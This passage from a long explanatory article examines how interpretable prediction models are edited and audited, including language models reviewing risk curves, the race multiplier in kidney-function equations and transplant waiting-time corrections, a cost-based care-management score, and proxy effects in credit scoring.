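The doctors also decided which graphs to keep in the model. Their agreement was 0.01, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had expected a low figure because the question was open-ended. Some doctors kept only graphs that matched their medical knowledge, while others kept most of them and intended to treat the predictions with caution. As in the loan study, people who could read a curve still disagreed about whether to accept it.

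Hegselmann and colleagues had also simplified the model so that doctors could review it in a reasonable time. An additive model with 714 inputs had an AUC of 0.872, about the same as the best neural network on this task. The doctors' version used 34 inputs and 34 pairs of inputs, and had an AUC of 0.850. Some of its graphs still made little sense on their own. For example, a patient's total score on a coma scale and each part of that score had separate curves, so a doctor had to read them together to see the effect.

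### Different curves from the same data

A curve also depends on the method that fitted it. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared several methods on the same datasets, including the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. Two of the additive models predicted reoffending almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.745 and 0.743, but the first showed almost no effect of race and the second a strong one.

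The first model came from a method that adds whichever input helps most at each step. This gives inputs with modest effects little or no weight, and correlated inputs take over their effects. Deleting the race curve from this model would barely change its predictions, which might still depend on race through the other curves. A related method that takes the inputs in turn gave race a visible effect, so Chang and colleagues consider it more suitable for finding bias.

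The fitting method can also create details that look meaningful. In data on intensive-care patients, models made from small decision trees had dips in risk at blood pressures of about 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute these dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above such thresholds. But when they replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones from a model with a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree methods still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. The sepsis model was also made from such trees, so the fitting method may have created some of the bumps that the physician removed. Chang and colleagues still recommend tree-based models overall, partly because smoother methods miss real sudden changes.

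### Choosing among models that fit equally well

If many curves fit the data about equally well, an editor might choose one of them instead of drawing a new one. Researchers call the collection of all nearly optimal models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, by Zhong, Chen and colleagues, presents a way to search the Rashomon set of additive models.

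Their method treats a model as a list ω of all its bin scores. L(ω) is its loss, which combines the errors on the training data with a penalty for complicated curves. The Rashomon set contains every ω whose loss is below a chosen limit, for example 1% above the lowest possible loss. If the bins are fixed, the loss is shaped like a bowl around its minimum, so an ellipsoid approximates the set well:

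(ω − c)ᵀ Q (ω − c) ≤ 1

Here c is the centre and the matrix Q determines the shape. The ellipsoid is narrow where a small change in the scores increases the loss a lot, and wide where the scores can change freely. If a user draws a curve that lies outside it, the program finds the closest model inside in a few milliseconds.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on a diabetes model whose blood-pressure curve jumped at about 60. When they asked for a curve that only falls, the program found one within the set. They also asked it to remove the jump by raising the scores to its left to a particular level, but no model in the set matched, and the closest one still had a small jump. They point out that GAM Changer, unlike their method, doesn't guarantee that an edited model still performs well.

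This partly answers the fear of arbitrary edits, because the data limit what an editor can do, but the limit is weakest for rare cases. In the intensive-care data, Zhong and colleagues examined a sudden dip in the curve for a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen. Of 10,000 models they sampled from the set, 7,012 had the dip, and some of the others had a jump upwards in the same place. They suggest that the models differed because the bin where the dip occurs contained only about 0.012% of the patients, so even a huge change to its score barely affected the loss. An editor could change the predictions for these patients in almost any way and remain within the set.

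Chang and colleagues explained a drop at nearly the same value differently. They said someone had filled in missing measurements, mostly from healthier patients, with the average of 332. That should put many patients at one value, so the two explanations are hard to reconcile. An editor would have to check the records before deciding whether to remove the drop.

The method can also rule out a needed edit. It measures loss on the old records, so if a treatment effect is strong and common there, models without it fit worse and fall outside the set. The user then has to raise the limit or accept a model that keeps part of the unwanted effect.

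### An edit that reduced accuracy

The pneumonia edits barely reduced accuracy, but larger edits can reduce it substantially. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, edited an additive model that predicted whether the ground had shifted sideways at each of 7,291 sites in the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The model predicted a lower risk where groundwater was very close to the surface, although wet soil should raise the risk. Only 21 training sites had groundwater less than 0.7 metres deep, and the ground had shifted at two of them.

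The researchers replaced the curves for groundwater depth, strength of shaking and distance to the nearest river with simpler ones that followed physical expectations. They also had to change the three pair terms that combined these inputs, because one of them still gave a low risk to sites with strong shaking and shallow groundwater. In each pair term, they replaced only the areas that differed most from what the new curves implied.

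| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| False alarms (share of all test sites) | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Missed cases (share of all test sites) | 13.2% | 12.8% |

At one site near a river, the ground had shaken strongly but not shifted. The original model predicted this correctly, mainly because a pair term subtracted 3.7 from the score. After the edit, the same term added 3.2 and the prediction was wrong. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the edited model's logic is better, and that the original was right for the wrong reason, probably because the data lacked information such as soil type.

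This argument is weaker for Christchurch than it would be for pneumonia. The pneumonia records showed outcomes under hospital care, so a safer model could look less accurate. No treatment affected the ground in Christchurch, so the edited model's additional errors are real errors about what happened. The edited model might do better in another earthquake with different soils, but all the test sites came from the Christchurch earthquake.

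### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing dozens of curves takes time, so researchers have tried giving part of the work to language models. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) converted each curve of a pneumonia model into a list of ranges and scores. They gave these lists to GPT-4 one at a time and asked it to point out surprising patterns. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models can describe and debug additive models.

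Risk curves are easy to misread, as GPT-4 did in one of its answers. Asked about an 82-year-old, it found the correct age score of 0.29, converted it to a probability and reported a 57.2% risk of death. Lengerich and colleagues count this as correct. But 0.29 is only the amount age adds to the total log-odds, and GPT-4 left out the model's constant term. About 11% of the patients in these records died, which corresponds to log-odds of about −2.1. Adding 0.29 gives a risk of roughly 14%.

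Liu and Yang (2026) tested a much stronger language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies, each with one deliberate flaw, such as a reversed effect for one risk factor. GPT-6 Astra could only request the models' predictions for patients it made up. It reviewed each flawed copy three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, usually listing it first. A script the researchers wrote to look for these kinds of flaws found all 24.

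GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, but 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. Most of the failed reports described a real feature of the model that was too small to pass, typically a step of about 0.15 in log-odds. GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 22.5 problems per review for the additive models built from small trees and 4.1 for the neural networks. An editor who acted on every report would spend most of their time on minor steps, so Liu and Yang suggest that a program check each report against the model before a person reads it.

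GPT-6 Astra missed only one flaw, which was in a logistic regression, the simplest kind of model in the study. It found all six flaws in the neural networks without any curves to read. The networks were small, with 25 inputs, the flaws were large, and the instructions named the kinds of problem to look for, so subtler or unexpected flaws may be harder to find. Liu and Yang did not ask it to repair the models.

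## A kidney formula and a care-management score

Two medical scores made Black patients in the United States look healthier than they were. An equation for kidney function contained a multiplier for Black patients, which anyone could read and remove. A commercial score used to select people for extra care did not include race, and deleting a term could not have corrected it.

### The equation and its multiplier

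Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. They can measure it directly by infusing a chemical such as iothalamate and tracking how quickly it reaches the urine, as *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* explains. This is impractical for routine care, so laboratories estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The estimate, called the eGFR, is given in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size.

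In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published this equation, where S is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre:

eGFR = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.9929^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

Here κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. In anyone with failing kidneys, S is larger than κ, so the factor with "min" equals 1. The last factor raises every Black patient's result by 15.9%.

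The 2021 version, which appears in full in *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*, has no factor for race and slightly different numbers elsewhere:

eGFR = 142 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

The values of κ are the same, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men.

American patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to collect waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. Take a Black man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.7, so that S/κ = 3.7/0.9 = 4.111:

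2009: 141 × 4.111^(−1.209) × 0.9929^50 × 1.159 = 141 × 0.1810 × 0.7003 × 1.159 ≈ 20.7

2021: 142 × 4.111^(−1.200) × 0.9938^50 = 142 × 0.1833 × 0.7327 ≈ 19.1

He qualifies under the 2021 equation but not under the 2009 one. Some hospitals kept the 2009 equation and simply deleted the multiplier, which gives 17.9. Each version lets him onto the list at a different stage of his disease:

| Version | eGFR at a creatinine of 3.7 | Creatinine at which the eGFR reaches 20 |
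|---|---|---|
| 2009, with multiplier | 20.7 | 3.81 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 17.9 | 3.37 |
| 2021, refitted | 19.1 | 3.56 |

The multiplier goes back to a 1999 equation from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease study. Only 187 of the study's 1,628 patients were Black. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the study's staff assigned ethnicity without explicit criteria, probably by skin colour. At the same measured GFR, the Black participants had more creatinine in their blood on average. Researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, an explanation that HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* calls a misconception and a stereotype.

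The difference in creatinine seen in 187 people appeared again in the data for the 2009 equation, which came from 8,254 people, almost a third of them Black, so it was not due to chance. But the proposed explanation has not held up, because adding measures of body composition to the equation does not remove the difference. Race was a proxy for something that nobody had identified, and the equation applied the same 15.9% adjustment to everyone a clinic had recorded as Black.

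### Deleting the multiplier or refitting the equation

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race in these estimates. After ten months, it recommended that all US laboratories immediately switch to the refitted equation. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* traces this choice mainly to a study by Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*.

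Deletion looks like the cleaner edit because it has perfect locality, in that every non-Black patient's result stays the same. Refitting retrains the equation on the old data without the race input, changing all the equation's numbers and therefore everyone's result.

Inker and colleagues compared the versions on 4,050 people from 12 other studies that had measured GFR directly. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute:

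| Version | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Deleting the multiplier replaces an overestimate in Black patients with an underestimate almost twice as large. Refitting halves that underestimate, but it introduces an overestimate for everyone else that is about as large as the underestimate that remains.

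The gap between the groups is 7.6 either way, so the remaining inputs did not take over the effect of race, presumably because age, sex and creatinine carry little information about race. Refitting the equation only changes how the gap is divided between the groups, and that division depends on who is in the data. When Inker and colleagues varied the share of Black participants from 0 to 100%, the error in each group changed but the gap did not.

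Deleting race from the kidney equation is similar to deleting a term from the pneumonia model. On a logarithmic scale, the kidney equation is a weighted sum in which race adds ln 1.159 ≈ 0.148 for Black patients and nothing for others. This term is not centred, so deleting it lowers the average estimate. If the developers had centred it, with 31.5% Black participants, it would have added about 0.101 for Black patients and subtracted about 0.046 for others. Deleting the centred term would have given the 50-year-old an eGFR of 18.7, fairly close to the 19.1 from refitting.

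So the task force's preference was mostly a judgement about who should bear the error. It wanted an equation that would not disproportionately affect any one group, and Inker and colleagues argue that refitting may be more equitable because it averages the difference over everyone. There were also practical reasons. Inker told Titus, who covered the decision for *CAP Today* magazine, that laboratories needed a standardised test they could all run, and creatinine already was one.

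The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine, by contrast, still supports the 2009 equation without separate values for Black people, which amounts to deletion. *CYSTATIN C* attributes this to the smaller share of Black people in European countries. The choice keeps estimates accurate for most Europeans, but if the American figures also apply in Europe, all of the error falls on Black patients.

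For an individual, these differences are all small compared with the uncertainty of the estimate. For all three versions, 85 to 90% of estimates in each group fell within 30% of the measured GFR, which is a range of 42 to 78 for someone with a true GFR of 60. The equations put 59 to 69% of people into the right stage of kidney function. A few millilitres matter most for the millions of people near a threshold.

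### Diagnoses and drug doses

An eGFR below 60 is one of the criteria for chronic kidney disease. Under the 2021 equation, more Black adults and fewer other adults meet this criterion. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites an estimate that the number of Americans with the disease falls from 29.6 million to 26.9 million. An analysis of 1.6 million Swedish adults found a similar decrease.

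Estimates of kidney function also affect drug doses, since the kidneys clear many drugs from the body. An estimate that is too high can lead to an overdose, and one that is too low can lead to a dose too small to work. Pharmacists have long relied on a different formula, Cockcroft-Gault, which its inventors derived in the 1970s from 249 veterans. That formula never had a term for race, so removing race from the CKD-EPI equation did not change doses based on Cockcroft-Gault.

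The two methods can disagree widely. Cockcroft-Gault estimates a man's creatinine clearance as (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine). If the 50-year-old weighs 80 kilograms, the estimate is 90 × 80 / (72 × 3.7) ≈ 27. The 2021 equation gives 19.1 for a body surface area of 1.73 square metres, or about 22 if the man's is 2 square metres.

A National Kidney Foundation working group recommended replacing Cockcroft-Gault with the 2021 equation (Healio, *National Kidney Foundation consensus*, 2025). In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide switch, with results adjusted for each patient's body surface area. Progress is slow even for diagnosis. McGovern (2026) notes in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly.

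### Objections to the new equation

Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equation treated people equally in the sense that matters, because Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR received the same recommendation. Williams writes that the new equation would remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million White and other non-Black adults and move others to a less severe stage. The net fall in diagnoses is smaller, at 2.7 million, because other people gain a diagnosis.

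The figures from Inker and colleagues support part of this. The gap in error between the groups was 3.2 with the old equation and is 7.6 with the new one. The new equation overestimates kidney function in non-Black people by 3.9, slightly more than the old one did in Black people.

Defenders of the change can reply that the same error does more harm in one group than in the other. Black Americans are over three times more likely than White Americans to experience kidney failure, and overestimating their kidney function delays diagnosis and referral. Defenders can therefore accept an underestimate as the safer mistake, though this argument is weaker for drug doses than for referral. Inker and colleagues argue instead that race is a social category that ignores the diversity within each group, and that the new errors are mostly smaller than the 30% margin doctors accept for many decisions.

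The direction of the errors is also less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the old equation's estimates were unbiased for Black participants and too low for others, though the gap of 3.2 remained.

Adding cystatin C, another substance in the blood that indicates filtration, would resolve much of the dispute, because its level at a given GFR does not seem to depend on race. When refitted equations combine it with creatinine, more than 90% of estimates fall within 30% of the measured value in both groups, and the gap between the groups is smaller. The task force asked for wider use of the cystatin C test, but it is relatively expensive and many laboratories don't offer it.

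### Giving back waiting time

Correcting the equation does not by itself restore the waiting time that patients lost under the old one. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, banned formulas with a race variable in July 2022. In January 2023 it ordered hospitals to look for Black candidates who would have qualified sooner without that variable. Under the rules in OPTN (2025), a candidate is eligible if an old record shows an eGFR above 20 that a race-neutral calculation would have put at 20 or less. The network then backdates the candidate's waiting time to the date of that test. One woman who spoke to Good Morning America had her start date moved from April 2019 to 2015.

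This repair requires the input that the equation dropped. The hospital has to know whether the system lists the candidate as Black, because the multiplier was applied only to those candidates.

Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 transplant candidates, and HealthDay (2026) summarises the results. From January 2023 to June 2025, 21,119 candidates were credited with extra waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years and the mean was 2.4 years (51,061 years in total), so some people must have gained far more than the median. By the end of the period, 7,484 of the credited candidates had a new kidney (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test*, 2026), though some would have received one without the extra time.

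The researchers estimated the policy's effect by comparing transplant rates before and after it began. The rate among Black candidates rose immediately by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, then fell by 0.10 a month. The rate among all other candidates did not change significantly when the policy began, then fell equally fast.

The transplant rate for other candidates rose by an estimated 0.6 per 1,000, which is indistinguishable from zero. Kidneys are scarce, so the extra transplants for Black candidates could have come at the others' expense. If all of them had, the others' rate would have fallen by roughly 5.3 × 31.1/68.9 ≈ 2.4 per 1,000, since 31.1% of the candidates were Black. The overall number of transplants grew during these years, which may have hidden a small loss.

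Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any extra time, and a separate study from CU Anschutz put the figure at 32% of listings. Khazanchi told the Inquirer that some patients had no diagnosis until their kidneys failed, so no earlier test exists. Others may have received no extra time because their hospital lacked the staff to search for old results, which were sometimes in another state.

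The choice of formula can also affect when a patient qualifies. SRTR (2024), the registry that analyses US transplant data, notes that hospitals may use any formula that has no race variable. Before 2021, laboratory reports typically listed two values, one for Black patients and one for everyone else (HCPLive, 2026). The second value came from the old equation without its multiplier. If the 50-year-old once had a creatinine of 3.5, his second value would have been 19.1, which would qualify him from the date of that test. The 2021 equation gives 20.4 for the same test, which would not qualify him.

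The policy's gain was also one-time. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive that the policy had made up for a past wrong and that getting patients onto the list is still the challenge. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* likewise reports that a new equation alone is probably not enough for equal care. Some patients want more than waiting time. Gore (2026) reported in March that a judge had allowed a discrimination suit over the old calculation to go ahead.

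### A score that predicted spending

The kidney equation had a sound target, because researchers had measured GFR directly in thousands of people and could calculate each version's error. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues, examined a commercial score that lacked such a target.

American health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so an algorithm ranks patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, the programme automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for enrolment and asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone else above the 55th percentile.

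The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. Its developer deliberately left out race. The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 and linked them to medical records, which showed how ill each patient was in the year the score referred to.

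At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

Yet the algorithm was good at its actual task, predicting costs. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. A developer who compared predicted with recorded costs for each race would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The paper lists possible reasons, including poor transport, the demands of a job, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. An accurate forecast of costs therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

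To show the size of the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing White patients with sicker Black patients, starting with those just above and just below the cut-off and continuing until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures are the study's best-known result, but no developer could use this procedure, because it swaps patients by race and relies on illnesses that had not yet occurred when the algorithm made its prediction.

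### Changing the target

A second experiment comes closer to a usable repair. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way and without race, changing only the target. They then looked at the top 3% of patients under each:

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
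| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, though the share stayed well below 46.5%. It also missed some expensive patients, which is a drawback for a health system that runs the programme to save money.

Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if people had been picked at random from the same score ranges.

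The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The company and the researchers then replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the patients, inputs and training procedure the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build an improved version into a later release.

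### Why there was no term to delete

With race absent from the inputs, the obvious edit was unavailable. Nor was the effect hiding in one proxy. Suppose, as an invented example, that the score had been a fully readable sum:

predicted cost = $1,000 + $500 × chronic conditions + 0.6 × last year's cost

Two patients each have four chronic conditions. One cost $8,000 last year, and the other, who has trouble getting to a doctor, cost $6,200. The model predicts costs of $7,800 and $6,720, so the second patient ranks lower despite being equally ill. Both of the model's terms slope in the right direction, so an expert reviewing them would see only that sicker people and people with high past costs will cost more, which is true.

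An editor could delete the term for last year's cost, and these two patients would then get the same score. But the remaining weight would still be in dollars, so an illness would count for what insurers usually spend on it, and a dangerous condition that often goes untreated would add little to the score. To repair each weight by hand, the editor would have to work out how much every diagnosis contributes to a person's need for care, which is what training on a measure of health does.

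Reading a model shows how each input moves the prediction, but it may not show that the model predicts the wrong thing, because every curve can be correct for the recorded target. A paired test that switches only a patient's race immediately reveals the 15.9% difference in the 2009 kidney equation, but it would have found nothing in the care-management score, which did not use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues found the score's problem by comparing scores with medical records from outside the algorithm.

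The score's target, cost, was publicly known. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted costs, and the industry considered that sensible. Guerdan and colleagues recommend imagining a perfect prediction of the recorded target. That thought experiment would have exposed the weakness without access to the model's weights.

Changing the target is a stronger repair than editing terms, but the new target needs the same scrutiny as the old one. The programme is meant to help the patients who would benefit most, but a count of chronic conditions measures need, and health systems only assume that patients with greater need benefit more. The count also depends on diagnoses, which require a patient to see a doctor. Black patients in the study averaged 1.9 active illnesses, against 1.2 for White patients, but made fewer outpatient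 visits, 4.3 a year against 4.9. Some of their illnesses were probably missing from the records, so a model trained on diagnoses may still rank them too low.

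## Credit scoring with and without a forbidden input

American lenders have to keep an applicant's race out of their credit decisions, so their models, like the care-management score, don't use it as an input. Other inputs can take over part of an omitted input's effect, as with asthma in the pneumonia data. For a weighted sum, a short formula gives the size of that part.

### How another input takes over the effect

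Suppose that a repayment score y depends on two yes-or-no inputs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Input x records whether the applicant has a co-signer, someone who promises to repay the loan if the applicant can't. Input z records whether the applicant belongs to a protected group:

y = a + b₁x + b₂z + e

The constant is a, and e is whatever neither input explains. The inputs are also related to each other:

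z = c + d·x + u

Here d is the slope of z on x, and u is the part of z that x can't predict. Substituting this expression for z gives:

y = (a + b₂c) + (b₁ + b₂d)·x + (b₂u + e)

The terms in the last bracket are unrelated to x, so a model trained on x alone gives x the weight b₁ + b₂d. If b₁ = 2, b₂ = −3 and d = 0.4, the weight is 2 + (−3) × 0.4 = 0.8.

The slope of 0.4 could arise because 70% of applicants with a co-signer belong to the group, compared with 30% of those without one. Co-signers are as useful as before, but once z is removed, having one is also a sign of group membership, so its weight absorbs part of the three-point penalty. Everyone with a co-signer then gets too little credit for it, including people outside the group. If d were above 2/3, the weight would turn negative and the model would penalise applicants for having a co-signer.

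Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. According to *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018), it can arise when a factor that affects the outcome is left out of the analysis but correlates with one that is included. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) traces the use of this idea to explain proxies at least as far back as a report by the US Federal Trade Commission.

Suppose that, in the same example, half of all applicants have a co-signer. The model without z subtracts 2.1 points (3 × 0.7) from everyone with a co-signer and 0.9 points (3 × 0.3) from everyone else. Members of the group lose 1.74 points on average, and other applicants lose 1.26. The remaining gap of 0.48 points is 16% of the original 3-point penalty.

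That 16% is also R², the share of the variation in z that x explains. Dropping the trait removes most of its effect when the only proxy is weak. But if hundreds of inputs together predict the trait well, R² approaches 1 and most of the effect remains.

Dropping a proxy as well can increase disparity. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a simulation in which two inputs together carried information about group membership. Removing one of them and retraining raised the paper's measure of disparity from 14.0% to 24.8%. With both inputs, the model could separate good risks from bad ones among people who shared a certain value of the remaining input. Without the removed input, it had to give all these people the same prediction, and they made up 85% of one group but only 25% of the other. *Big Data and Discrimination* reports a similar problem in a simulation based on real mortgage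 data, where restricting the inputs could have little effect on disparities and could even widen the gaps in price.

### Training with the trait and predicting without it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose the opposite order. The developer includes the trait during training, so that the weight on each other input reflects only that input's own effect. The model then scores every applicant using the trait's average value. In the example, half the applicants belong to the group, so each person's score is a + 2x − 3 × 0.5. This is the same as deleting a centred term from an additive model, which is how the asthma effect was removed from the pneumonia model.

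The table compares this method with the alternatives. The last column gives the average squared difference between each method's predictions and those of the model that uses both inputs.

| Method | Weight of a co-signer | Group's average score minus that of others | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use both inputs | 2 | −2.20 | 0 |
| Drop the trait and retrain | 0.8 | +0.32 | 1.89 |
| Pope and Sydnor | 2 | +0.80 | 2.25 |
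| Drop both inputs | none | 0 | 2.05 |

Pope and Sydnor's method restores the full weight of having a co-signer, and members of the group score higher on average because more of them have one. The method predicts the old records less well than a model retrained without the trait. This is expected because the retrained model gets some of its accuracy from the proxy effect.

Pope and Sydnor tried the method on data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which American states use to predict which unemployed people will run out of benefits. They report that it can eliminate proxy effects while keeping accuracy that would be lost by banning the contentious inputs. The invented example is an exception, because banning both inputs gives a smaller error than their method. The proxy effect there (1.2) is larger than the weight x has left when z is missing (0.8). With d = 0.1,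 their method has the smaller error, 2.25 against 2.95 for banning both inputs. A developer therefore has to measure the loss of accuracy for each model.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020) include this kind of model among their remedies for proxy discrimination, but it has several weaknesses. One is that it requires data on the trait, which most lenders outside the mortgage market don't have. Prince and Schwarcz also suggest making firms collect and disclose such data.

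The method also keeps every difference in the other inputs. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that race-blind government underwriting software approves minority applicants less often than White ones. Minority applicants tend to have much lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to the value of the home, and observable risk factors explain most of the gap in lenders' denials. A lender that used Pope and Sydnor's method would still deny minority applicants more often than White ones. *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms* (2016) goes further and removes information about the trait from the other inputs. In the co-signer example, this would mean subtracting 0.4 from x for each member of the group, which closes the gap. But the lender would need to know each applicant's group when making the decision, and would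 score people with the same finances differently depending on their group.

Boosted trees pose another difficulty because they have no separate term for the trait. A developer can score each applicant twice, once as a member of the group and once as a non-member, and average the two scores. This works only if the trees used the trait. If they relied on its proxies instead, the two scores will be nearly the same and averaging them will change little, as with the reoffending model whose curve for race was almost flat. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* describes a check for this, in which an auditor trains the model with and without the trait and looks for inputs that matter less when the trait is available. The check can fail when two inputs are equally useful, because the training procedure may pick either one.

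### Forcing a direction during training

Many lenders use scorecards, which give points for each input and add them up. An analyst can change the points by hand, for example so that more debt never earns a higher score. With boosted trees, developers can instead specify which way an input may move the score, and the training program rejects any split that moves it the other way.

Take 100 applicants with no debt, of whom 90% repaid their loans, and 400 with a little debt, of whom 95% did. A tree would normally separate them. If the predicted chance of repayment may never rise with debt, the program has to keep them together and predict the overall rate:

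(100 × 0.90 + 400 × 0.95) / 500 = 0.94

The prediction rises by four points for people without debt and falls by one point for the others. The average squared error rises from 0.0560 to 0.0564, so the constraint barely reduces accuracy here. It would reduce accuracy more if it covered many applicants or contradicted a strong pattern. The edits to the Christchurch earthquake model, for example, noticeably reduced its accuracy.

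Redrawing a curve after training leaves the rest of the model unchanged, but a program training under a direction constraint keeps adding trees. Later trees can use the number of open accounts to find the same inexperienced borrowers and lower their scores again. This helps accuracy, but it restores a penalty the lender may have wanted to remove. A direction constraint also does nothing about proxies that affect the score in the expected direction, such as income, which can carry information about race even if more income always raises the score.

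### Searching for a better model at Upstart

Lenders can also look for a different model instead of adjusting individual inputs. As with the Rashomon sets of additive models, many models may predict defaults about equally well while approving different people. A developer trains many models, with different inputs and settings or with a penalty for gaps between groups, and measures each one's accuracy and approval rates on loans held back from training. If a model approves 40% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants, the ratio is 0.8, and the developer looks for an equally accurate model with a ratio closer to 1. The developer uses race only in this comparison, so the chosen model doesn't need it as an input. The developer also doesn't need to know which input carries the effect, so the search is suitable for models that people can't read.

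The lending company Upstart gave outsiders an unusual chance to try this. Its machine-learning model used nontraditional inputs such as education, which had raised concerns about discrimination. Under Upstart's agreement with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, the law firm Relman Colfax monitored the model and published four reports.

The monitor found no evidence that any one of Upstart's inputs acted as a close proxy for a protected trait. But as the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) noted when the second report came out, such an analysis can't rule out proxies that form when several inputs interact. The joint proxies in the simulation above are of this kind.

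However, Relman Colfax (2024) found approval gaps for Black applicants and identified an alternative model that would probably have reduced them while still meeting Upstart's business needs. The monitor found no gaps in price, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024). A model with no obvious proxies among its inputs can therefore still produce a disparity that a different model could reduce.

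Getting Upstart to adopt such a model was harder. Relman Colfax had found a promising alternative in 2022, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete. The monitor then recommended applying the same search to the new version. Upstart ultimately accepted nearly all the monitor's recommendations but rejected the alternative model, saying that it would reduce accuracy unacceptably. Upstart proposed its own alternative, but the monitor did not validate that model's benefits, and the parties reached an impasse.

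The disagreement was about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up, and accuracy is itself uncertain. Relman Colfax recommended accounting for the range within which any model's future performance might fall. Suppose a lender tests a model on 5,000 approved loans and 10% of them default. The margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way, so an alternative with a default rate of 10.3% may be no worse. A lender that demands exactly equal accuracy would reject it. But a 0.3-point difference is a significant cost if it persists across billions of dollars in loans, and the lender can't tell from such a small test whether it will.

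### Earnest's scorecard and its staff

People may not check a model for disparities even when they can read it. In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to end an investigation, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, details the allegations. Earnest denies them and admitted no wrongdoing.

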